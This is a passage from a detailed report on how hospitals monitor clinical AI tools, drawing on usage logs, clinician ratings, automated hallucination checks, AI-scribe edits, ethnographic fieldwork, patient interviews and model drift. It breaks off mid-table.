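The Penda results are stronger evidence that clinicians neglect good advice than that they trust bad advice. In the trial, clinicians fully followed about a fifth of the advice behind red alerts, although the panel approved of most of that advice. But neither study measured automation bias directly, and clinicians could also trust green results too readily. In the 2025 study, the rating panel found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was green. In many of these visits the clinician never saw the result, so the figure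 does not show that anyone relied on it, but it indicates how many errors could be missed if clinicians stopped checking when the result was green.

To measure automation bias, an auditor needs cases in which the tool was wrong, and a comparison group that did not see its advice:

effect of wrong advice = (share who act on it after seeing it) − (share who do the same without seeing it).

Silent mode, in which clinicians don't see the tool's recommendations, provides a comparison group. For example, if 30% of clinicians who see a wrong recommendation act on it, and 10% of those who don't see it do the same thing, seeing the advice accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points. It is hard to find enough wrong advice for this comparison. The trial's panel judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. At that rate, reviewers would have to read nearly 2,400 alerts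 in each group to find 100 wrong ones. Simulated cases with deliberate errors are quicker, but clinicians may check more carefully when they know they are in a test.

Using a tool for a long time could also change clinicians' skills. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which a section's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes, though they may also have learned how to write notes that the tool would not mark red. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on such tools for long periods could erode skills, and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists who had worked with AI. A hospital could investigate by returning the tool to silent mode for a few weeks for some experienced users, then having reviewers compare these clinicians' decisions in those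 weeks with the ones they made before they had the tool.

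## What can be learned from clinicians' conversations with AI assistants?

Analysts can count how often clinicians override an alert because each alert makes one recommendation. An open-ended assistant is harder to score. A surgeon and a discharge nurse could ask for a summary of the same patient's record and need different summaries. A doctor may also use one line of a long answer without clicking anything that would record its use.

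Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR gives a language model access to a patient's whole record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ChatEHR "automations" that apply fixed instructions to many patients, for example to find those who might be suited to hospice care. The team tests each automation against answers that clinicians have agreed on. ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient. No set of tests could anticipate all their questions, so the team studies the chat logs.

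Stanford opened the chat window to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. Shah and colleagues report 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. They also report 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 answers over almost the same period, so the 23,000 may be closer to a count of answers than of conversations. By July 2026 there were more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

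### Sorting questions into tasks

The team first groups similar questions to see how well the assistant handles each kind of work. At Stanford, GPT-4.1 rewrites each question as a short task, such as "Generate discharge summaries". Software then groups tasks with similar meanings into 1,000 clusters and merges nearly identical clusters, which left 849. Summaries made up 30.3% of queries. Another 27.6% were record reviews, such as checking whether a patient had recently had chemotherapy. GPT-4.1 also sorts questions by type of language task, so "Summarize this patient's medical history" counts as summarising and "What is this patient's medical history?" as question answering.

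Clinicians checked the sorting on 100 random queries. Two of them agreed with 73.5% of the clinical labels on average, and two others agreed with 69.5% of the language labels. Mistakes on this scale make approval rates for different tasks look more alike than they are. Suppose users like 50% of the answers on one task and 80% on everything else. If 26.5% of the questions filed under that task belong elsewhere, its measured approval will be about 58% (0.735 × 50% + 0.265 × 80%). The sample also misses most of the 849 clusters, so clinicians should read more questions from a cluster before anyone acts on its figures.

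Rewriting also removes detail. In one example that Stanford gives GPT-4.1, a request for a summary focused on back and leg pain becomes "Summarize patient clinical history". A request for everything a patient has said about stopping dialysis could end up in the same cluster, and a poor answer to it would not be visible in the average.

Duke Health's assistant, Scout, answers questions about one patient's record and cites a source for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorted 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users by purpose, by the work requested and by the form of the output. A doctor developed the categories and a language model applied them, but the researchers did not estimate the model's accuracy. The researchers dropped four other categories, including the stage of the clinical workflow, because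 a doctor's review found that the model could not assign them reliably from the prompt alone.

### Ratings and the people who give them

Users' feedback can then be linked to each task. About 5% of ChatEHR users rate answers, and two-thirds of their ratings are positive. Among the five most common clinical tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. Approval of history summaries was 67.3% when users asked for a summary and 77.3% when they phrased the request as a question.

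The most common task therefore had the lowest approval of the five, so it is a good place to start reading conversations. Reviewers might find factual mistakes, or they might find a conflict of objectives, where accurate summaries are organised around the wrong problem for the specialty that asked.

Ratings can mislead because users choose when to give them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are good, and users rate 2% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. The hospital would receive 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, an approval rate of 44% for a tool that gives good answers 80% of the time.

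Users at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, rated a smaller share of their AI assistant's answers once it became part of ordinary work. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report that 28 doctors in a one-month pilot rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations but gave only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the rate was higher in the pilot because it had attracted keen volunteers who knew researchers were watching. Busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. Even a positive rating may hide a complaint. One doctor gave a thumbs up but commented that the assistant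 had reported details of an eye operation inaccurately.

Griot and colleagues suggest reading random samples of conversations as well. If reviewers read 300 and never see a particular problem, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1% of conversations (roughly 3/300), provided they would recognise the problem if it appeared.

### Unsupported claims

Stanford also uses software to check summaries against the patient's record. The software splits both into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 pieces of the record that are closest in meaning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether they support every clinically relevant fact in the summary piece. A second prompt sorts unsupported claims into hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

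In 719 summaries from the first three months, the software found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). Half of the summaries had one or none. The average doesn't account for severity, so a misdated scan counts as much as an invented diagnosis. In a manual review during the earlier pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, and the overall plan of care.

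The method adapts VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. On sentences written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. But the patients' records supported most of these sentences. If the records support 90% of a set of sentences, a detector that approves every sentence will be right 90% of the time and miss every error.

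Clinicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Where at least one of three clinicians judged a statement unsupported, agreement was only 31% to 34%. This figure is lower than it would be for all statements because it excludes those that no clinician objected to. If one clinician objects and the other two don't, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%. The result suggests that many objections came from a single clinician, and for those statements there is no firm answer to check the software against.

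Stanford's version uses a different model from VeriFact and checks blocks of text instead of single statements, so the 92.7% may not apply to it. Its counts are probably more useful for comparing months or model versions than for measuring exactly how many errors a summary contains.

VeriFact also treats the record as true and complete. In the Brussels pilot, a doctor reported a hallucination because the assistant had written that palliative care was under consideration, which was not in the notes, but the doctor added that the statement was true. The method cannot detect omissions, which were the most common reason Brussels doctors gave for a negative rating. For example, a summary could leave out a patient's wish to avoid further surgery and still contain no unsupported claims.

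### What hospitals count as a benefit

Stanford estimates that ChatEHR saved $6 million in its first year. Its finance team counts cost savings, time savings and extra revenue. For the chat window, Shah and colleagues assume that each query saves a clinician 10 minutes of searching. With 100 people a day making three queries each, and a doctor's time valued at $120 an hour, the saving is

100 × 3 × (10/60) × $120 = $6,000 a day,

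or about $2.2 million a year if use is the same every day.

The ChatEHR team says this leaves out the benefit to patients. In one case, ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another hospital that helped pathologists identify a cancer after almost 70 laboratory stains had been inconclusive. The team considers the value of that better care nearly impossible to quantify.

Leaving patients out could also hide a conflict. One automation identifies patients who could move to a less intensive site, and the freed beds bring in an estimated $2 million or more a year. That estimate would be the same even if some patients were unhappy about moving. The hospice automation saves about 6,570 hours of staff time a year, but the team found its impact hard to value, partly because the hospital has no dedicated hospice unit and few ways to earn money from freed beds. The calculation does not include whether more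 patients received the care they wanted at the end of life.

Yeh and colleagues did not assess task performance or clinical outcomes in their deployment study. An earlier randomised trial found that Scout reduced task time by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The deployment logs show that people kept using Scout, but not whether its answers to the thousands of new prompts users wrote were as good as in the trial. The most active fifth of users ran 59% of the tasks, so the totals are less informative about what everyone else needed.

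### Comments and edits on AI-written notes

With an AI note-writing tool, doctors can correct the draft before signing it, and a hospital can compare the two versions. *IMPACC Monitoring*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes how the university chose measures for these tools. A panel of AI officers, informaticists, data scientists, clinicians and researchers rated each proposed measure from 1 to 9. Measures went forward if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The description does not mention patients on the panel. Under these rules, a measure of how well notes record patients' wishes could score 9 for importance and still fail because it scored 4 for feasibility.

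Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied doctors' comments on one of UCSF's note-writing tools. Only 55 of 470 doctors left any, covering 467 of 50,123 visits, and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, 390 remained. Of these, 72 concerned medication errors and another 59 concerned missing or poorly recorded discussions, including the options and risks of surgery and what patients had decided. Such omissions can affect later care, because the next clinician may rely on the note to learn what the patient wanted.

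The comments don't show how common these problems are. As Dai and colleagues point out, doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Comparing drafts with signed notes would capture those corrections, but reviewers would need to look at what changed as well as how much, because correcting 50 mg to 5 mg deletes only one character, while a doctor might rewrite a whole paragraph for style. If many doctors keep adding patients' reasons for refusing an operation, the tool is probably leaving out something they consider important. An unedited note, like an accepted alert, doesn't show whether the doctor checked it.

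Some edits reflect disagreement about what a note is for. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 pieces of feedback on Hyperscribe, a note-writing tool from Canvas Medical, where several of the researchers work. In 18, clinicians complained that notes were too close to a transcript or too compressed. The right amount of detail depended on the specialty, billing requirements and personal style, so the company let users supply examples of the notes they wanted.

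Error reports fell from 79% of feedback on Hyperscribe in September to 30% in December, and the researchers credit the company's fixes. The fixes may well have helped, but the share would also have fallen if dissatisfied users had stopped sending comments.

### Signs of a conflict

Some patterns in a usage log suggest a conflict even if nobody has complained, though each has other explanations.

| Pattern | Conflict it may suggest | Another explanation |
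|---|---|---|
| A doctor rephrases a request several times | The usual answer leaves out what the doctor needs | The first request was vague |
| Users leave after one answer | The answers don't help with their work | One answer was enough |
| Users keep adding the same instructions | The default output suits a different purpose | They prefer a certain style |
| Staff use the tool for unexpected jobs | Its designers misjudged what staff need | The tool is useful for more than one job |

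About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions contain only one question. Shah, Ambers and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians mainly use it to find and summarise information, but a doctor who gave up after a poor answer would leave a similar record. The record system's audit log might show that she then searched the notes herself, but she could have been checking a good answer, which the hospital should want her to do. The Stanford team warns that users may check less as they get used to the tool, and recommends tracking how often they open the source documents.

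Scout treated every task separately, so analysts would have to link one user's successive requests about the same patient to find any that were rephrased. Prompts that specify the output in detail are easier to find. One user who wanted a cancer history for genetic counselling wrote, "Do NOT provide summary at the end. Do NOT repeat information." If many genetic counsellors add the same instructions, Duke could change their default output.

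Some Scout users checked whether physiotherapy charges were for sessions of less than eight minutes. Others asked when a patient had met Medicare's criteria for sepsis, or screened patients for clinical trials. Research, administration and quality reporting together made up about 4% of tasks. These uses don't in themselves conflict with patient care, but they could if the hospital adjusted Scout to suit billing or reporting staff and its answers became less useful to doctors.

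Patients seldom appear in these conversations except through what clinicians type. Only 0.8% of Scout tasks were requests for a message or document for a patient or someone outside the hospital. If a doctor asks for chemotherapy options and gets an excellent list, the conversation will look successful in the log even if the patient wants no more chemotherapy. The logs also leave out clinicians who avoid the assistant. In the Brussels pilot, 5 of the 28 doctors stopped using it after trying it, and someone would have to ask them to find out why.

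Users also won't react to a mistake they don't notice. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary prompt for Scout found that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The answers looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians document medicines could spot the error. Duke corrected the prompt before any affected summary entered a patient's chart, and later instructed Scout never to calculate doses. Because Duke gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every use, it could have traced affected users if the error had appeared later.

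### Privacy and staff surveillance

Conversation logs contain confidential information about patients and show what clinicians didn't know or had trouble finding. Hospitals need to protect both groups, but removing too much information from the logs makes conflicts harder to detect.

The Brussels hospital ran the assistant on its own servers and completed a data protection assessment before launch. To protect patients' anonymity, the researchers sorted conversations using only the first message and an automatically generated title. They acknowledge that a conversation's purpose sometimes changed later. This method would also miss a doctor's repeated attempts to get a useful answer.

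Duke gave its classifier the text of each prompt but not the patient's chart, Scout's response, or the user's or patient's identifier. The file used for analysis also left out the prompts. These data are enough to count tasks, but a reviewer needs to see the response, and often the chart, to judge whether the response met the doctor's aim. A hospital could let a few authorised reviewers read a sample of complete conversations inside its secure systems, and give everyone else only the totals for each task.

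Scout users must acknowledge that Duke logs their activity for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development, and may contact them about surveys. Clinicians also need to know whether managers can use the logs to judge them. One resident asked Scout to summarise a baby's delivery and explain what a resident in neonatal intensive care needed to know. That is a sensible request from someone in training, but a manager could see it as a weakness in a performance review.

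If clinicians expect managers to read their questions, they may stop asking them or turn to a chatbot on their own phones. The hospital would then lose its record of the difficult questions, and patient information might leave its systems. Yeh and colleagues similarly found that restrictions on writing prompts led staff to develop them in personal documents, outside Duke's oversight. Hospitals can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, reporting results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, and keeping the logs out of routine performance reviews. They should also say in advance when someone may reconnect a code to a name, for example to warn a doctor that an answer about a current patient was dangerously wrong.

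## What do interviews and observation find that logs miss?

A usage log will show full adoption if doctors open an AI tool's results in every case, even if they then ignore them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) found something close to this in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, a study of three radiology departments at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews. All 40 radiologists formed their own opinion of each scan and then clicked to see the AI tool's result, but only those looking for lung cancer regularly let it affect their diagnosis. Those reading mammograms or judging the maturity of children's bones mostly ignored it.

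In both lung and breast imaging, the tool's results differed from the radiologist's judgment in most cases, and the tool gave no explanation. The lung radiologists investigated by zooming in on the marked area, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. One found three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so they usually glanced at the marks and moved on. One told the researchers, "It's actually just another step for me to do."

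The interviews show why the breast radiologists ignored the tool, but not whether they were right to, because Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term outcomes to check against. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it benign after further imaging. Following the tool might have spared that patient the extra tests, but only an audit could show how often this happens.

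### Work outside the software

Researchers can also shadow staff through a shift, noting what they do. This can reveal work that a tool creates but does not record. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis, created a lot of this work at Duke University's hospital system. Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation there. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) then describes the tool's introduction into ordinary care.

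Rapid response nurses watched the scores on a tablet and called the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. Royer's (2020) summary of Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* explains that the nurses had not seen these patients and were now raising a diagnosis with doctors who ranked above them. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked why the model had rated a patient as high risk, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". The nurses worked out how to pass on a risk score without annoying the doctor. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and found that it was often hidden and undervalued.

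A log would show a high score followed by treatment, and the hospital might credit the model. Elish and Watkins wondered whether patients benefited because the nurses' calls kept the doctors alert to sepsis. If so, another hospital could use the same software without the nurses' calls and see little improvement.

The fieldwork also found that managers and emergency doctors had conflicting goals. Managers saw the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, while emergency doctors did not consider catching sepsis a priority there and complained that the tool limited their discretion. MIT reports that Kellogg, a researcher at its business school, also found that Duke's doctors felt overridden. The remedy was a change in procedure rather than in the model, with nurses taking care to protect the doctors' autonomy.

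Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand created work for patients too. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, and the tool could in principle read them in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview the nurses who used the tool (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

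The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images for falling below its quality threshold, often when nurses had taken them in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted, which is a workaround (an unofficial step staff add to get past an obstacle in the system). Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. while the clinic managed only ten screenings in two hours.

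However, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* analysed 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme and found that the tool was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The study's total of 2,412 referrals combined patients who had eye disease with those who had unusable images or poor vision. The image quality threshold protected the tool's accuracy, but some patients had to make another journey as a result.

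In interviews, some nurses also said they hoped to use the tool's results to prove their own readings to doctors who dismissed them, an aim nobody had designed for. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A log might show such a nurse running the tool on patients whose diagnosis she already knew, and an analyst could easily conclude that she lacked confidence.

### How advice enters a judgment

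In a think-aloud session, clinicians say what they are thinking as they work through a case. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used this method with 24 intensive care clinicians at a US hospital system. Each made treatment decisions for four past sepsis patients, one without AI and three with recommendations from a replica of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model. The model sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned from patient records which combinations seemed most likely to keep patients alive.

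Clinicians sometimes ignored or trusted the advice, but they often followed one part and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might agree that a patient needs a vasopressor but want to try more fluid first. A log that recorded the final order could show this as a rejection, even though the advice influenced the plan. Clinicians in the Penda trial also often followed only part of the advice.

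The sessions took place on Zoom, and no patient's care depended on them. Participants saw the versions of the advice in a fixed order, with more information each time, so any increase in trust could have come from the added explanation or from getting used to the tool.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support some of these findings, but few observe tools in live use. For *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues wanted to review only qualitative studies of tools already in clinical practice. They found so few that they widened their criteria, and only 8 of the 21 studies they reviewed involved such tools. The review excluded image readers and language models.

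The clinicians in the study by Parsons and colleagues gave much the same reason for ignoring tools as the breast radiologists had. An emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score "because it has not proved helpful to what we do next". At one hospital, clinicians found percentages hard to act on, and the developers replaced them with three risk levels soon after launch. The study also found a benefit that an override rate would miss. Even when clinicians disregarded a prediction, it often led them to order another test or consult a colleague.

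Evidence on how seniority affects the use of AI tools is less consistent. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using AICare, a tool the researchers had built and the clinicians' hospitals had already adopted. Senior clinicians explored the data to challenge the tool's reasoning, while junior ones used it to organise their own. Lebovitz and colleagues had found that senior and junior radiologists used their tools in similar ways. The findings may differ because AICare displays the factors behind each prediction, while the radiology tools gave no explanation. AICare also increased clinicians' confidence without clearly improving their accuracy, which is a reason to watch for automation bias. The study relied on set tasks, so it provides little evidence about interruptions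 or extra work on an ordinary day.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They concluded that explanations help establish trust but matter less once users know a tool well. None of the participants reported using AI-driven decision support at work, so this conclusion is partly a forecast of how they would behave. The scenarios used in the interviews contained only correct predictions, and participants might have cared more about explanations if some had been wrong.

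Some of the most recent evidence on nurses' experience of live tools comes from journalism. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an emergency shift that Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, worked a few years ago. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart received the software's advice to the charge nurse as an instruction. A log could show that staff accepted the alert without recording what the person carrying it out thought. This is one nurse's recollection, but it resembles what happened at Duke, where the tool's advice also passed through people of different rank.

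Modi (2026) argues in *When AI Becomes Extra Work* that AI decision support changes workflows, authority and incentives, and raises the risk of burnout unless hospitals reorganise the work around it. Her article is not a field study, but the fieldwork at Duke is consistent with her argument.

The newer studies confirm that clinicians ignore output they can't act on, and that advice can influence a decision without determining it. They add much less about hidden work, because finding it requires someone to watch a tool in use. Zhu's and Rahman's participants and the people studied in Parsons's review were all health professionals, so these studies can't show whether patients' aims differed from what the tools promoted.

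### A study that hospitals can repeat

A hospital could look for conflicts without ten months of fieldwork by interviewing six people from each of four groups: heavy users of a tool, clinicians who override it unusually often, people who could use it but don't, and people whose work it affects indirectly, such as nurses who take the extra blood samples. The hospital can find the first two groups in the usage log, but it has to find the non-users in the staff list because they aren't in the log. The frequent overriders should be clinicians who override the tool more than colleagues with similar patients do, because a clinician with unusual cases may have good reason to reject standard advice.

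Observation should come before interviews and include nights and weekends, when fewer staff are available to do extra work. The observer notes every call, handwritten list or repeated test that results from the tool, and who does the extra work. These notes help the interviewer ask about things that staff no longer notice.

Each interview should cover two or three of the person's own cases from the past fortnight. For a user, these might include an accepted recommendation, an override and a patient who got worse without an alert. Questions about AI in general tend to produce general answers. Rossetti (2026) quotes a nurse from a national sample who said, "You can't replace nursing judgment and nursing experience." A hospital could not use that comment to decide which settings to change. An account of why the nurse dismissed a particular alert would be more useful.

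The interviewer asks what the clinician was trying to achieve and what the patient wanted before bringing up the tool's advice. If the advice comes up first, the clinician may describe an aim that fits it. The interviewer then asks what the clinician did when the advice appeared and who else had to do something because of it.

Researchers then code the transcripts, labelling passages so they can compare them. For each case they record the clinician's aim, the patient's aim if anyone knew it, and what the tool's output promoted. If these differ, they record whether the cause seems to be a wrong target, a wrong trade-off, a third party's interest or a poor fit with the work or the patient's values. Isolated errors and cases with no conflict each need their own code, or the researchers will see conflicts where there are none. Rahman and colleagues had a second researcher check the first one's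 coding and resolved disagreements by discussion. They also sent the preliminary findings to all 14 participants, and eight replied.

The last step is to turn each theme into something that a log or an audit can count.

| What people describe | What to count |
|---|---|
| Doctors open the result and ignore it | Share of cases in which the diagnosis changes after the result appears |
| Nurses have to chase doctors about alerts | Calls per alert, from a one-week tally |
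| The score arrives after the ward round | Share of discharge decisions made before the score was available |
| Staff keep a paper list because they don't trust the screen | Share of wards still using the list three months after a fix |
| The tool suggests treatment that patients have already refused | Share of sampled recommendations that contradict a recorded wish |

Some of these counts require new data. To count changed diagnoses, the radiology software would have to save the radiologist's first opinion before showing the AI result. Researchers should also take a sample of the cases that the new measure picks out and show it to the people who raised the theme. If a nurse says most of the cases are not what she meant, the researchers should revise the measure's definition.

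### From a field note to a count

Suppose an observer at an eye clinic writes: "The nurse photographs the left eye three times, and the tool rejects all three photos. She says the eye looks normal to her. The patient must go to the hospital next week and will lose a day's pay."

When the observer asks, the nurse says that she wants to find disease without sending healthy people on long journeys. The patient wants to know whether his sight is at risk and can't easily miss work. The tool's setting avoids judgments based on poor images, and whenever it rejects one, the clinic's protocol sends the patient to hospital. The researchers code the case as a wrong trade-off, and the measure that follows is

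unnecessary trips per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × (share rejected) × (share of those who travel) × (share of travellers who need no treatment).

In a hypothetical programme, the tool rejects the images of 210 out of 1,000 patients. Of these, 126 go to the hospital, where doctors find that 21 need treatment, so 105 trips are unnecessary. The other 84 patients never go. If disease is as common among them as among those who went, about 14 need treatment and don't get it. A report on the tool's accuracy would show neither problem, because it would cover only the 790 patients whose images the tool accepted, and the tool could be 95% accurate on those.

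A programme can use the same measure to test a remedy. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the Thai study's protocol was changed so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of everyone being referred automatically. If specialists in the hypothetical programme could clear 150 of the 210 patients this way, only 60 would need to travel. The programme should still re-examine a sample of the 150, since specialists can miss disease in a poor photograph.

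Breaking the results down by clinic helps to show why images are rejected. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for rejected images in Thailand. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a Temple University study in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. The Hospitalist's coverage of the study included a suggestion to monitor each photographer continuously. The programme should also record the room and the camera, because otherwise a nurse working in bad light could look careless.

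### Patients who don't know about the tool

Patients in the Thai study had agreed to take part, so they could talk about the screening. In ordinary care, patients often don't know that a tool played any role. At St. Michael's, for example, a discussion about palliative care can begin because CHARTwatch put a patient on a list. Such a patient can describe what she hoped for, whether anyone asked her about it, and how much time, money or worry the care involved, even though asking her opinion of the AI would be pointless. A researcher can then compare her answers with the log.

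An interview with a patient could have two parts. The first asks about her care and doesn't mention software, so that her opinions about AI don't colour her account. In the second, the interviewer explains what the tool predicted or recommended and asks whether she would have wanted her doctors to respond to it differently. The hospital should invite both patients whom the tool flagged and patients whom it didn't, so that an invitation doesn't reveal a risk score. It should tell patients at the start that the interview will later cover the technology used in their care. If the tool predicted that a patient might die soon, a clinician who knows her should decide with the researchers whether and how to discuss the prediction with her. Relatives may be able to speak for patients who have died or are too ill to take part, though their aims may differ from the patient's.

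*New Performance Measurement Framework for Realizing Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 147 sources, interviews with six experts and advice from a committee that included patient representatives. Its measures include whether patients thought a recommendation was appropriate, the financial burden on them, how far they shared in the decision, and whether workarounds persist. They also include whether a tool takes account of what patients report. For example, a system that supports chemotherapy decisions should consider numbness or pain from nerve damage, which may not appear in any test result.

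Some of the measures, such as technical problems that patients report, assume that patients use the tool themselves. For a tool that only staff see, a hospital would have to ask patients about its effects instead. It could add two questions to an existing patient survey: "Did anyone ask what mattered most to you?" and "Did your treatment fit with that?" The hospital could then compare the answers of patients the tool flagged with those of similar patients it did not flag, and use interviews to explore the reasons for any differences.

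Patients can also help with the analysis. A small panel could read anonymised cases and check the researchers' codes before anyone turns those codes into measures. If staff coded an early discharge as a success, a panel member who has been sent home too weak to climb the stairs might disagree.

### Bias, sample size and cost

People who agree to an interview are often those most interested in the technology. Rahman and colleagues started with their own clinical contacts and asked them for more names, and all 14 participants saw potential in AI. Drawing names from the log and the staff list reduces this bias, but clinicians can still decline, so the study should report how many do in each group.

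Staff may also hesitate to criticise a project that their managers support. An interviewer from outside the department can help, as can a promise that managers will see themes rather than transcripts. In a group of only six people, though, colleagues may recognise a story from its details. Staff may also hold back criticism when the interviewer works for the vendor. Beede worked for Google when she studied its tool, and although her team published many criticisms, some nurses may have been polite to them. People also behave differently when someone is watching, and they can later misremember or justify their decisions. Checking an account against the log may show, for example, that a doctor who remembers reading an alert closed it within a second.

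Small samples can establish that a problem exists but not how common it is. If a problem affects a share *p* of staff, the chance that *n* randomly chosen interviewees include nobody affected is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a problem affects 10% of staff, the chance that no interviewee has experienced it is about 8% with 24 interviews but 53% with six. A problem that doesn't come up in six interviews with one staff group may therefore still exist in that group. The real chance of missing it is higher, because some people who have experienced the problem won't mention it.

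Staff time is the other constraint. If each one-hour interview takes five more hours to prepare, transcribe and code, 24 interviews take 144 hours. With 20 hours of observation and 20 hours to write up the notes, the total is 184 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could not do this for all of them every year. It could reserve the full study for tools it is about to introduce on more wards, or whose logs contain a pattern with two plausible explanations, and use a few hours of shadowing for the rest.

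## How does monitoring differ when a tool's behaviour changes over time?

Audits, logs and interviews show how a tool served its users only during the months they cover. After that, the laboratory may change a test, the vendor may release a new version, or the ward may start taking different patients. How much of the monitoring a hospital has to repeat depends on whether the tool itself has changed or only the conditions in which it is used.

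### Which tools change after release

Most medical AI does not keep learning from each new patient, although many people believe it does. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, quotes Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, who says that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. A locked model's learned parameters stay fixed until someone releases a new version, so it applies the same calculation to its thousandth patient as to its first. Readers can easily get the wrong idea from the research literature. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Abtahi co-wrote, opens by saying that machine-learning models in healthcare "learn and adapt over time", which can be true of a series of versions but not of a single locked model.

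A continually learning model updates its parameters from new data while in use. The clearest examples are health apps that learn when to send people prompts.

| Tool | What can change | Who would know | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as NEWS | Patients, equipment, guidelines and staffing | Anyone who compares the printed rule with current practice | The rule against current guidelines, its alert rate and its PPV |
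| Locked model in a changing hospital | The inputs, the outcome rate and the relation between them | Nobody, unless someone compares new data with old | Inputs, calibration, and PPV at the threshold in use |
| Model replaced by new versions | Any output, on the day of the change | The supplier, and the hospital if the supplier tells it | Fixed reference cases, responses to patients' values, and the alert threshold |
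| Continually learning model | Any output, at any time | Someone who stores the model's successive states | Reference cases on a schedule, and the goal the model learns to pursue |

Language models from outside suppliers usually belong in the third row. The hospital's screens may look the same after the supplier replaces the model. A hospital can ask the supplier to keep it on a named version and to give notice before withdrawing that version.

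### Kinds of drift

Statisticians classify drift by which part of the data has changed. Here *X* stands for a model's inputs, *Y* for the outcome, and P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*X*) | P(*Y* \| *X*) | A ward starts admitting younger patients |
| Label shift | P(*Y*) | P(*X* \| *Y*) | Flu becomes more common in winter |
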